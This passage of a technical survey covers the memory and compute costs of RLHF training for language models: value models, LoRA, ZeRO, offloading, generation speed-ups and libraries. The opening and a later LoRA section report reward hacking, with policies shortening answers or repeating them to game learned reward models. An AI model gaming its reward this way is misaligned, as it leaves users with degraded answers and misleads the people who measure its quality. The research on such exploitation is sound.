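A frozen value model is also a learned reward, and the policy can exploit it. When Li and colleagues used its raw prediction as the reward in an earlier run, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps and its accuracy fell by 17 points. The value model gave longer answers lower scores even when they were correct, so the policy could raise its reward by writing less. Li and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the effect of length and rounding the result to 0 or 1. A version without the rounding reached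 29.2% on the 2026 AIME, a maths competition, compared with a peak of 25.0% for ordinary PPO. It later fell to 16.2%, below where it had started.

Researchers dropped the value model partly to save memory and partly because many believed it made training on long answers unstable. Li and colleagues instead attribute the instability to making several updates per batch. Of their 29 runs that did this, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 runs that made a single update. The runs also differed in their rewards and starting models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

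### LoRA and shared weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the whole model but trains very little of it. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The number $r$ is the rank. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 16 hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

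Only the added matrices, together called an adapter, need gradients and optimiser state. In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, a rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model had 43.6 million parameters. At 16 bytes each, these parameters take 0.7 GB, and an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about the same.

Frozen weights can also serve more than one model. The policy and the reference model differ only by the policy's adapter, so switching the adapter off recovers the reference model. Santacroce and colleagues call this dynamic LoRA. If the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, switching off its adapter recovers the reward model in the same way. Their Hydra-RLHF uses a single frozen model, the trunk, for all four roles. The trunk has one output layer that predicts tokens and another that returns a score, plus one adapter for the policy and one for the value model.

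Quantisation shrinks the frozen weights by storing each one in fewer bits. At 4 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 GB instead of 14. QLoRA, which combines quantisation with LoRA, made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one GPU, according to *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026). The rounding makes the model slightly less accurate, and the GPU spends extra time converting the weights back to 16 bits before each multiplication.

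The next table gives calculated totals for 7-billion-parameter models, in gigabytes.

| Set-up with LoRA | Frozen weights | Adapters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with four separate models | 56 | 1.4 | 57 |
| PPO with dynamic LoRA | 28 | 1.4 | 29 |
| GRPO with a separate reward model | 28 | 0.7 | 29 |
| PPO with a Hydra trunk | 14 | 1.4 | 15 |
| PPO with a 4-bit Hydra trunk | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5 |
| GRPO with a program as reward | 14 | 0.7 | 15 |
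| DPO | 14 | 0.7 | 15 |

These savings overlap, so they cannot simply be added together. With dynamic LoRA, removing the value model frees less than 1 GB, because it shares its frozen weights with the reward model. LoRA also narrows the memory gap between PPO and DPO from 126 GB to about 15 GB, or to almost nothing with a Hydra trunk.

Training with LoRA still uses much of the working memory, because gradients must pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapters. Santacroce and colleagues measured memory use for Llama 7B on 80 GB A100s. PPO with LoRA needed 68.0 GB per GPU with one sequence at a time, compared with their estimate of 220 GB for full training. Hydra-PPO's models took only 15.9 GB, which left room for four sequences at a time. Total memory use was slightly higher, at 71.1 GB, but the time per sequence fell from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds.

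GPT-4 compared the resulting answers. For Llama 7B, Hydra-PPO had an average win rate of 55.5%, ahead of PPO with separate LoRA models at 50.7% and supervised fine-tuning at 48.6%. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, PPO with separate models did better than Hydra-PPO, at 56.6% to 52.3%. The Hydra-PPO paper suggests that a small trunk may not have the capacity to both generate and score answers. Using one adapter for both the policy and the value model saved a little more memory but did worse than supervised fine-tuning on Llama 7B.

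Hydra-RLHF also restricts the experiments a researcher can run. The trunk learns to write and score answers from the same data, so every training example needs a pair of compared answers, and ordinary fine-tuning datasets can't be used. Because the reward model is part of the trunk, a project that compares several reward models has to train a new trunk for each.

### Whether LoRA matches full training

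The strongest evidence that LoRA can save memory without learning much less than full training comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The company trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems and Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set, and found that LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning even at rank 1.

They explain this by counting the information that training supplies. A program that marks an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit per answer, so 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store them. A reward model's score carries more than one bit, but it is still one number per answer, so the argument should extend to RLHF.

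Thinking Machines Lab got this result by trying a range of learning rates for every set-up, and LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full training. The adapters also had to cover the large feed-forward layers, since adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse.

Yin and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and told readers to stop using standard LoRA for RLVR. The model averaged 40.5% on maths benchmarks before training, 44.9% after full fine-tuning and 42.5% after LoRA at rank 32. LoRA at rank 1 produced no gain. DoRA, a variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 46.6%. However, they used the same learning rate for every method and tried only lower alternatives, so standard LoRA may have been training too slowly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DoRA led LoRA by only 0.2 points, but they did not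 test full fine-tuning at that size.

The study by Kazakov and Javat from November 2026 agrees with parts of both. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on hard maths problems, with these results from one random seed:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 79.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 76.2% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% |
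| Full training | 77.3% |

In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, adapters with low ranks matched full training, but those with high ranks failed completely. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such failure at rank 128 with the same base model. A lack of capacity can't explain the failure, since adapters with higher ranks have more capacity. The information argument shows only that an adapter can hold what the policy needs to learn, and training can still fail to learn it. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate and one pass through the data for all ranks, and say that tuning each rank separately might change the rank at which training fails.

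A gap of two or three points between single runs in these tests could easily be chance, because Kazakov and Javat's full training averaged 73.2% across three seeds with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Their test on logic puzzles gave a larger gap, 11.8% for LoRA at rank 8 against 19.1% for full training, but it also used a single seed.

Other work mostly supports LoRA. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which can reduce an adapter to a single trainable number, and reports that it keeps most of the reasoning gains from full training on Qwen2.5 models. In *SRPO* (2026), LoRA at rank 128 reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on a maths competition, although SRPO differs from ordinary reinforcement learning by giving feedback on every token.

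Most of these tests used maths or logic problems with a checkable answer. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes the most relevant result for alignment, from an experiment with PPO and human feedback on LLaMA-7B. LoRA matched or slightly exceeded full training and used far less memory. LoRA doesn't prevent the policy from exploiting its reward model. Santacroce and colleagues saw LoRA-trained policies learn to repeat their answers on StackExchange questions, so a group with little GPU memory can still study reward model exploitation.

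A low-rank run at a well-chosen learning rate seems a reasonable substitute for full training in much academic work, though searching for that learning rate uses up some of the savings. LoRA also reduces computation to about 67% of that of full training, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results. It skips the gradients of the frozen weights, which speeds up the update but not generation.

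### Splitting the data across GPUs

In the simplest form of multi-GPU training, every GPU holds a full copy of all the models and processes a different part of the batch. ZeRO, the method that Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced, removes these duplicates in three stages. It first splits the optimiser state among the GPUs, then the gradients as well, and finally the weights. With eight GPUs, each needs the following permanent memory, in gigabytes:

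| What the GPUs split | PPO | GRPO, no reference model, program as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 252 | 112 |
| Optimiser state | 105 | 38.5 |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 80.5 | 26.3 |
| Optimiser state, gradients and weights | 31.5 | 14 |

Splitting memory across GPUs doesn't reduce the total, so it only helps groups that have several GPUs. It also requires fast connections between them, because when the weights are split, each GPU has to fetch every layer from the others just before using it. This is tolerable when a model processes a whole batch in one pass, but very slow in generation, which needs all the layers again for every token. This is one reason many projects keep a separate copy of the policy for generation.

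### Offloading to CPU memory

A group with a single GPU can move data to the computer's ordinary memory, which costs far less per gigabyte. The optimiser state is the best data to move, because the GPU doesn't need it while computing gradients. Offloading it cuts the GPU memory needed for PPO from 252 GB to 84 GB, and for GRPO with a program as reward from 112 GB to 28 GB. Yin and colleagues combined offloading with the second stage of ZeRO.

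Running Adam on the CPU slows each update. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, 14 GB of gradients must move off the GPU and 14 GB of new weights must move back. A PCIe 4.0 connection, common with A100s, carries at most about 32 GB per second in each direction, so the transfers take about a second in total, and the CPU then has to update all 7 billion parameters. This is a serious delay in supervised fine-tuning, where an update may take only a few seconds. It matters much less in a run like that of Li and colleagues, with one update every seven to ten minutes.

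Frozen models are even easier to offload. The reference and reward models only need to be on the GPU while they score a batch, and moving 14 GB takes about half a second each way. A project can therefore use the KL penalty without keeping the reference model on the GPU permanently.

### Updating on part of each answer

None of these methods saves much activation memory, which grows with the length of the answers. Hwang and Kim's PS-PPO (Prefix-Sampling PPO) reduces it by computing gradients only up to a randomly chosen token in each answer. The policy still generates the whole answer, and the reward is still based on all of it.

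Ignoring the later tokens would bias the training, so PS-PPO multiplies each token's gradient by $1/\xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is the probability that the update reaches token $t$. A token that the update reaches a quarter of the time counts four times as much when it does. The result, averaged over many random cut-offs, equals the full update.

The method sets these probabilities separately for each prompt. They are high where the answer could still turn out right or wrong, and low once the outcome is fairly clear. Hwang and Kim found that the outcome often becomes clear early. Of a 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers on one maths benchmark, 93% already had at least an 80% chance of success three quarters of the way through.

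On maths problems with answers of up to 1,024 tokens, updates covered 128 tokens on average. Each update took 1.77 seconds, compared with 3.23 for DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, and average accuracy was about the same. Update time was 33–45% lower than the baselines', and peak memory was 15–17% lower. These times exclude generation, so the percentage saved over a whole step is smaller.

The results with learned reward models are more relevant to RLHF. Hwang and Kim trained Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks, helpful answers and positive film reviews:

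| Measurement | DAPO | PS-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours) | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| Peak GPU memory (GB) | 77.9 | 45.7 |
| Average reward | 8.13 | 7.85 |

The 41% memory saving is much larger than on the maths problems, and it allows training that would nearly fill an 80 GB GPU to fit on a 48 GB one. The reward was slightly lower than DAPO's but higher than ordinary GRPO's 7.26.

This method makes updates noisier, because a few tokens carry large weights. Average maths accuracy fell from 37.9% to 34.0% when updates used 64 tokens instead of 128. The noise may matter more in some alignment research. For example, a model can begin with a refusal and then give the dangerous instructions anyway, in which case the tokens that matter most come late.

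### The smallest GPUs on record

A laptop can be enough for a model with 1 billion parameters. Schoeninger ran out of memory when he first tried GRPO on an RTX 3080 laptop with 16 GB, so he chose LoRA settings that would fit on it. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model improved from about 19% to 40.5% on school maths problems after one pass through the data. But he measured memory use on a rented H100 and does not say which machine completed that run.

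Hwang and Kim used eight A100s for their maths experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, which took about four hours. With LoRA, much less hardware should be enough. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* describes PPO with LoRA as particularly appealing for models of this size on a single GPU. By the arithmetic above, GRPO with 4-bit weights and a program computing the reward needs about 4 GB of permanent memory. That should leave enough room for generation and activations on a 24 GB consumer card if batches are small and the generation software shares the frozen weights.

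The closest documented example to 32 billion parameters is *TUDUM* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to reason in Turkish. It used four 141 GB H200s for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, then applied a form of GRPO, but it doesn't report the hardware for the GRPO stage. In 16-bit form, a 32-billion-parameter policy takes up 64 GB of an 80 GB GPU before generation starts. At 4 bits it takes 16 GB, so a LoRA run on one such GPU looks feasible. Training all the weights would need at least seven of these GPUs, even without a reference, reward or value model.

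## Why generating answers takes most of the time, and how it is sped up

A language model can process a 1,000-token answer in one pass, but it needs 1,000 passes to generate one. In most recent measurements, generation takes between half and four fifths of online training time.

### One token at a time

Generation starts with a single pass over the prompt, which fills the KV cache. The GPU then repeats a cycle, called decoding, for each new token. It reads all the weights from memory, computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, picks a token at random according to those scores, and adds it to the text. The next cycle needs that token as input, so it can't start until the token has been picked.

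Memory bandwidth sets a minimum time for each cycle. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second, so for a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights

$$\frac{14\ \text{GB}}{2{,}000\ \text{GB/s}} = 7\ \text{ms per token}, \qquad 16{,}384 \times 7\ \text{ms} \approx 115\ \text{s}$$

A chat answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes at least 7 seconds, and a reasoning answer of 16,384 tokens takes almost two minutes. The GPU must also read the KV cache in every cycle. In a model with full attention, the cache grows to 8.6 GB by the end of the longer answer, which adds about 35 seconds.

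Generating each token takes about 14 billion operations, two per parameter. An A100 can perform 312 trillion per second at its peak, so the arithmetic takes about 0.05 ms of a 7 ms cycle, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Training on the finished answer makes much better use of them because all 16,384 tokens go through the model together. Training needs three times as much arithmetic per token, but at half the peak speed it takes under 5 seconds.

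Batching uses some of the idle capacity. Once the GPU has read a weight, it can apply it to many answers before reading the next one. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for Llama 3.1 8B, which took 15.4 ms to add a token to a single answer and 24.4 ms to add one to each of 128 answers. Total output rose from 65 to about 5,200 tokens per second, but each answer took 59% longer to write. In the A100 example, batching stops helping at around 150 answers, when the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, but the KV cache often fills the memory before the batch gets that large.

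Batching can't shorten the longest answer, and in ordinary synchronous training the update can't start until that answer is finished. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that in one batch from Llama 3.1 8B, half the answers finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123. Zhao and colleagues found that a single unfinished answer accounted for 46% to 82% of generation time, depending on the length limit.

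Ordinary chat has the same problem on a smaller scale. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a million real chatbot conversations, the median answer had 378 tokens, while one in twenty had more than 1,373.

### Work and depth in PPO, GRPO and DPO

Besta and colleagues compare the algorithms by work and depth, two measures from parallel computing theory. Work is the total number of operations, and depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Depth therefore limits speed even with unlimited hardware.

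For $B$ prompts with $K$ answers each, prompts of $S$ tokens and answers of $T$ tokens, the work of one PPO step is approximately

$$BK(S+T)\Big[\underbrace{C_\pi}_{\text{generate}} + \underbrace{C_{\text{ref}} + C_R + C_V}_{\text{score}} + \underbrace{3C_\pi + 3C_V}_{\text{train}}\Big]$$

where $C$ is the cost per token of one forward pass through the policy ($\pi$), reference model, reward model ($R$) or value model ($V$). Training costs three times as much as a forward pass because computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations as the pass itself. GRPO omits both terms for the value model. DPO keeps only $C_{\text{ref}} + 3C_\pi$, and applies it to both answers in each pair.

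With models of equal size, the formulas give these totals, in forward passes:

| | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per token: generating | 1 | 1 | – |
| Work per token: scoring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Work per token: training | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Work per token: total | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Depth of one step | $T + 3$ | $T + 3$ | 3 |

Generation is only a tenth of PPO's arithmetic, but it accounts for nearly all of the passes that must run one after another. With 1,000-token answers, a PPO step requires about 1,003 sequential passes, compared with three for a DPO step. GRPO does 40% less arithmetic than PPO but doesn't reduce the number of sequential passes. Even excluding generation, PPO needs more than twice as much arithmetic per token as DPO.

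The depth figures apply only with enough processors to run all parallelizable work at once, which no university group has. They also exclude the work of writing the answers DPO trains on, because those were written before training began.

Besta and colleagues add that generation does not have to be the bottleneck. The reward model can score finished answers while the policy is still generating the longer ones. This overlap keeps some of the scoring from adding to the total time, but it uses extra memory.

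### Measured shares of generation time

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, quote earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step. Their own tests gave much lower figures, and others vary even more:

| Measured by | Set-up | Time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenRLHF*, 2024 | Llama 2 7B, PPO, A100s | 80% |
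| Wang and colleagues | RLHF with all four models | over 68% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, eight A40s, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 64–82% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B, first 20 steps | 58–71% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Ordinary answers / long reasoning answers | 49% / 58% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B and 14B, GRPO, four GPUs | 32–71% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, PPO, eight A100s, answers of up to 5,120 tokens | 31% |

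Better software explains part of the spread. The 80% figure comes from a profile that *OpenRLHF* used to justify adding vLLM. With vLLM and 16 A800s, generation for the same model took 263 of 471 seconds, or 56%.

The time spent updating the value model explains much of Li and colleagues' low figure. Without it, the generation share would have been 42%. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) describes another run with a value model, in which generation took 43.7% of the time and the value model 34.0%. A low share can therefore mean that the rest of the step is slow. Li and colleagues' length limit probably lowered the share too. In closely related runs, it cut off more than a quarter of the answers, which stops a few very long ones from delaying the batch.

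Longer answers usually raise the share of time spent on generation, as both Zhao and Gholipour found, but not always. Yang and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four A800s with and without long reasoning. Generation took 70% of the time with long reasoning, when answers averaged 9,405 tokens, and 71% without it, when they averaged 658. Longer answers also give the policy more text to train on, so training takes longer too. The gap between the longest answer and the average one affects generation's share more than the average length does.

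Hardware affects both sides of the ratio. Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter base model spent 71% of its time generating on A800s but 56% on RTX 4090s. The 4090s have only 24 GB of memory, so the training state had to move in and out of CPU memory, which made training slower. (The batches on the 4090s were also twice as large.)

More GPUs can generate more answers in parallel. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) used 64 H200s for a 14-billion-parameter model and notes that generation would take a larger share of the time with fewer engines. Generation also takes much of the time in small projects. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), it took at least half the time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four A40s, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 81% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

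These shares limit how much training can gain from faster generation. Removing generation would make training five times as fast if it takes 80% of a step, but only 1.45 times as fast if it takes 31%.

### Dedicated generation engines

Engines such as vLLM and SGLang were built for chatbots with many users. They waste little KV-cache memory, so more answers fit in a batch. They also start a new request as soon as an answer in the batch finishes, and they combine many small GPU operations into one launch.

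*OpenRLHF* compares its software with DeepSpeed-Chat, an older library, on 1,024 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model and 16 A800 GPUs. vLLM cut generation time from 590 to 263 seconds, and the time for the whole run fell from 855 to 471 seconds. Copying the new weights into vLLM took about 4 seconds.

Apart from the memory for a second copy of the policy, the main drawback is that the engine and the training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This can happen even when their weights are identical, because they round numbers and order their calculations differently. PPO and GRPO rely on the ratio between two such probabilities, so the mismatch makes an update look slightly off-policy when it isn't. Gholipour and colleagues warn that this can distort training without any visible error.

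Installing a generation engine is the obvious first step for a small lab, because the engine is free and helps as much on a single GPU as on a cluster.

### Sharing the GPUs or splitting them

Generation and training can take turns on the same GPUs or run on separate ones. When they take turns, every GPU works on the current phase, but the software has to switch between phases. Yang and colleagues found that switching took 1% of the time in each step when an H100 system generated long reasoning answers, and 21% when RTX 4090s generated short pieces of code.

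Splitting the GPUs avoids the switch and lets the two phases overlap, but each phase gets fewer GPUs. In the test against DeepSpeed-Chat, *OpenRLHF* gave four of its 16 GPUs to the policy, four to the value model, two each to the reference and reward models, and four to vLLM. Its training phase took 171 seconds, compared with 126 for DeepSpeed-Chat, which trained on all 16.

A good split is harder to find on a machine with few GPUs. Four GPUs can only be split one and three, two and two, or three and one, and whichever side finishes first sits idle. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, a two-and-two split kept four H100s busy 83% of the time. With only one GPU, the phases normally take turns.

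### Training on slightly stale answers

Splitting the GPUs between generation and training only helps if generation continues while the policy trains. In this setup, called asynchronous training, some answers come from an older policy. Most systems limit how many updates the current policy may be ahead of the version that wrote an answer's first tokens. When new weights arrive, the engine can pause an unfinished answer and continue it with the new policy, so a single answer may come from several versions of the policy.

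Yang and colleagues' system, CTRL, takes overlap further by running generation and training on every GPU at the same time. Decoding mostly uses memory bandwidth and training mostly uses arithmetic, so they compete less than one might expect. On an H100, the units that multiply matrices were active 10% of the time during generation alone and 51% when training ran alongside it.

Both phases would not normally fit in GPU memory, so CTRL keeps the optimiser state in CPU memory and loads the weights onto the GPU a few layers at a time. With an 8-billion-parameter policy on four RTX 4090s, peak memory was 23.5 GiB per card, just under the 24 GiB limit.

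The next table shows throughput, in tokens per second, for a 14-billion-parameter model on four H100s. The baseline is verl, a widely used training library, running the phases one after another.

| Maximum age of answers (updates) | verl | CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,159 | 5,129 |
| 2 | 6,157 | 7,303 |
| 4 | 5,898 | 7,788 |

With no staleness allowed, CTRL is no faster than the baseline because the phases have to run one after the other. Allowing staleness of up to two updates makes it 42% faster, and raising the limit to four adds only another 7%.

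Across 24 workloads with a limit of two, CTRL processed 1.11 to 2.24 times as many tokens per second as the better of verl's two asynchronous modes. Much of the largest gain came from how CTRL handles training data on 24 GB cards. When every arrangement used the same training code, running the phases together on maths problems was 1.10 to 1.26 times as fast as alternating between them. Splitting the GPUs was still faster for short coding answers in small batches, where CTRL reached only 86% of the split arrangement's speed.

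CTRL is unusual among these systems in that Yang and colleagues tested it on the kind of machine a university group might own. However, it needs about 150 GB of CPU memory to hold the optimiser state and three copies of the weights for an 8-billion-parameter policy, and the test machines had 1 to 2 TiB. In a small benchmark on a single RTX 4090, running generation and training together completed 1.24 to 1.31 times as much work as running either alone, so combining them should also help a lab with one GPU.

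The effect of staleness on the policy is less clear. *RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which stale answers made training less stable and the final model worse, but ordinary PPO already tolerates some lag. A limit of one or two updates seems a modest risk for most projects. A study of how on-policy data affects a model's behaviour should avoid staleness, because it changes what is being studied.

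Throughput alone doesn't show whether a method shortens training, because a faster run may need more steps to reach the same quality. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods and found reported improvements in both the efficiency of generating answers and the amount learned from them for only 12.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding generates each answer faster without using an outdated policy. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, which takes little time because it has few weights to read. The policy then checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps them up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token, and the draft model continues from there. With the right acceptance rule, the answers have exactly the same probabilities as in ordinary decoding.

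The gain comes from reading the policy's weights less often. If each check yields three tokens on average, the 16,384-token answer needs about 5,500 passes through the policy, and its minimum time falls from 115 seconds to 38 seconds plus drafting time. This works best when few answers remain and the arithmetic units are idle. With a full batch, checking guesses that the policy then rejects takes time away from other answers.

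Wang and colleagues' RLHFSpec therefore changes the number of guesses as the batch shrinks. It also moves unfinished answers from busy GPUs to less busy ones. In one example, an engine working on 24 answers produced 1,453 tokens per second, while another working on a single answer produced 103. Moving five answers from the first engine to the second raised their combined output from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second.

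The tests used Llama 3.1 8B on eight L40S GPUs with 48 GB each, and answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Plain speculative decoding made generation 1.18 times as fast. Adjusting the number of guesses raised this to 1.95, and moving answers between GPUs raised it to 2.32. On chat prompts, the full system generated answers 2.10 times as fast as verl on average, but the whole run was only 1.47 times as fast because the other phases took as long as before.

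The draft model has to resemble the policy, but training keeps changing the policy. If the two become less alike, the policy will reject more guesses and the speedup will shrink. *EfficientRollout* has the policy draft its own guesses. *SRT* (2026) takes guesses from the policy's earlier answers to the same prompt, which become more useful as training repeats the prompts. Neither method needs a second model in memory, so both should suit a lab with one GPU, though *SRT* can't help on the first pass through the data.

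### Spreading one long answer over several GPUs

Tensor parallelism splits every layer of a model across several GPUs, so each reads only part of the weights for a new token. The GPUs then have to exchange results within every layer. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on the time per token:

| Answers in progress | Two GPUs per copy of the model | Eight GPUs per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4 ms | 9.6 ms |
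| 128 | 24.4 ms | 30.9 ms |

Small groups of GPUs are faster at the start of a batch, and one large group is faster for the last few answers. A system called PAT begins with small groups and merges them when it predicts that merging will save more time than the switch takes.

PAT cut generation from 134 to 88 seconds and the whole step from 173 to 126 seconds on eight H100s, with Llama 3.1 8B and answers of up to 24,000 tokens. On eight A40s, which have slower connections, PAT was between 1.05 and 1.27 times as fast as verl, with the largest gain for the longest answers. A switch on the A40s took 5.5 seconds of a 447-second step. Restarting the engine instead would have taken 59 seconds and used up much of the gain.

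PAT keeps training fully synchronous, so stale data is not a concern. It needs several GPUs in one machine, so it can help a lab with a full eight-GPU server but not one with a single card. Implementing it also took about 3,500 lines of changes to verl and SGLang, more than most alignment researchers would want to maintain.

### Paying only for the GPUs in use

Serverless computing is a cloud service that starts a program on request and charges only while it runs. Wei and colleagues' RLHFless uses it to release each GPU once it finishes generating its answers. Before each step, RLHFless predicts the length of each answer from the lengths of earlier answers to the same prompt. It then groups prompts with similar predicted lengths, so that GPUs with only short answers can stop early, and chooses how many copies of the policy to start.

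RLHFless also processes each prompt only once. When several GPUs generate answers to the same prompt, each normally computes its own copy of the prompt's KV cache. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and four answers per prompt, this duplication used about 22% of GPU time.

On two machines with eight L40S GPUs each, and in simulations of a larger cluster, RLHFless was up to 1.35 times as fast as the best existing system and up to 44.8% cheaper. The cost saving depends on being able to return a GPU within seconds and stop paying for it. A group that owns its GPUs gains nothing from releasing them unless someone else can use them. A university cluster that assigns whole machines for a day at a time doesn't let users return GPUs that quickly. Sharing the prompt's cache and grouping answers by length could still save time on a fixed set of GPUs.

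The simplest way to speed up generation is to generate fewer tokens. Cutting the limit per answer from 16,384 tokens to 1,000 lowers the minimum time for the longest answer from 115 seconds to 7. Such a limit works for many alignment experiments on chat behaviour, but not for research on long reasoning.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

An ordinary reward model only reads an answer before scoring it, but a generative one first writes out its reasoning. Developers use generative reward models for tasks like creative writing and long answers to open questions, and the written reasoning can make the scores more informative. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* that developers have trained DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, among other models, with generative reward models.

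A reward model that writes out its reasoning adds a second round of decoding. It can't start on an answer until the policy has finished it, so the two delays add up for the slowest answer. A 7-billion-parameter reward model needs at least another 14 seconds on an A100 to write 2,000 tokens of reasoning. It also needs its own KV cache, and its outputs vary in length as the policy's do.

The PivotRL system moves GPUs between generating, scoring and training within a single step. It keeps copies of both models in the cluster's CPU memory, so a GPU can load whichever is needed within seconds. On 128 GPUs, PivotRL processed 1.81 to 2.05 times as much as a system that ran the phases one after another, and 1.50 to 1.95 times as much as one that split the GPUs between phases in fixed shares.

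PivotRL is a tool for large clusters, since it relies on having many GPUs to reassign and fast connections between machines. In one of its examples, the weights of the 30-billion-parameter reward model alone take 60 GB in 16-bit form, which is most of an 80 GB GPU. A lab with one to eight GPUs is better off using a small ordinary reward model or strictly limiting the length of a generative one's output. Some alignment questions therefore take more compute to study, because written reasoning seems most useful for judging the qualities that are hardest to score in one pass, such as whether an argument is honest.

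### TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and ROLL

Few researchers build these systems from scratch. TRL works much like the other training scripts from its developer, the company Hugging Face. verl was the basis for CTRL, PAT, RLHFSpec and RLHFless. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) introduced ROLL, a library from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Library | Small set-up on record | Lines of core code in 2025 | Main software to learn |
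|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | One GPU | 19,071 | Hugging Face's libraries |
| OpenRLHF | PPO with a 7B model on four RTX 4090s | 8,523 | Ray, vLLM, DeepSpeed |
| verl | GRPO with an 8B model on four RTX 4090s | 32,325 | Ray, vLLM or SGLang, a training library |
| ROLL | One GPU | – | Ray, vLLM or SGLang, DeepSpeed or Megatron |

The set-ups are not directly comparable. The verl set-up is the smallest machine Yang and colleagues tested, and verl may well run on less. ROLL's developers say it supports training on one GPU but don't give a model size. They also used ROLL to train a model with over 200 billion parameters on thousands of GPUs for two weeks.

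TRL is the easiest of the four for a newcomer. The other three use Ray, a system for running one program across many processes and machines, and users need to know some Ray to work out why a run has stalled or run out of memory. *OpenRLHF* argues that verl's tightly connected parts are hard for academics to learn. The line counts, also from that paper, are a crude measure. DeepSpeed-Chat had the least code of the libraries compared, at 2,378 lines, but was also slow.

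Libraries that are simpler to use can be much slower. *OpenRLHF* reports that one pass through a set of school maths problems with GRPO took 1,657 seconds in its own library and 5,189 in TRL. Someone with a small GPU budget may therefore save more time by learning a harder tool than by using any of the scheduling methods above.

It is less clear whether OpenRLHF or verl is faster. *OpenRLHF*'s developers tested both on eight H200s and report average speed-ups over verl of 1.22 to 1.68 times, depending on model size. Geometric means of the times they list give lower speed-ups, of 1.15 to 1.39 times. On eight L40S GPUs, Wang and colleagues found that verl was about twice as fast over a whole run. The version of OpenRLHF they used could not move model weights to CPU memory, so it had to train in very small batches. Their result is more relevant to labs with smaller cards, since an L40S has 48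 GB of memory and an H200 has 140 GB.

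## What a project costs and what hardware academics have

One online training run on a small model takes about a day on a single GPU. A paper usually requires many runs, because researchers have to search for good settings, repeat experiments with different random seeds, train baselines and restart failed runs. Most academics can use about four GPUs at a time. That is enough for many small online projects, but a careful comparison can take months when the model generates long answers.

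### From one run to a paper

If one run costs $c$ GPU-hours, a project costs roughly

$$C = c\,(M S + T)(1 + f)$$

where $M$ is the number of methods compared, including baselines, $S$ the number of seeds for each, $T$ the number of tuning runs and $f$ the share that failures add. Suppose a group compares three methods with three seeds each, after trying four learning rates per method. That makes 9 + 12 = 21 runs. With 30% added for failures, the project costs about 27 times as much as one run.

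The number of seeds depends on how much results vary. If scores have a standard deviation of $s$ points across seeds, the gap between two methods' averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/S}$. For a true gap of $d$ points to equal two standard errors, a group needs

$$S \approx \frac{8 s^2}{d^2}$$

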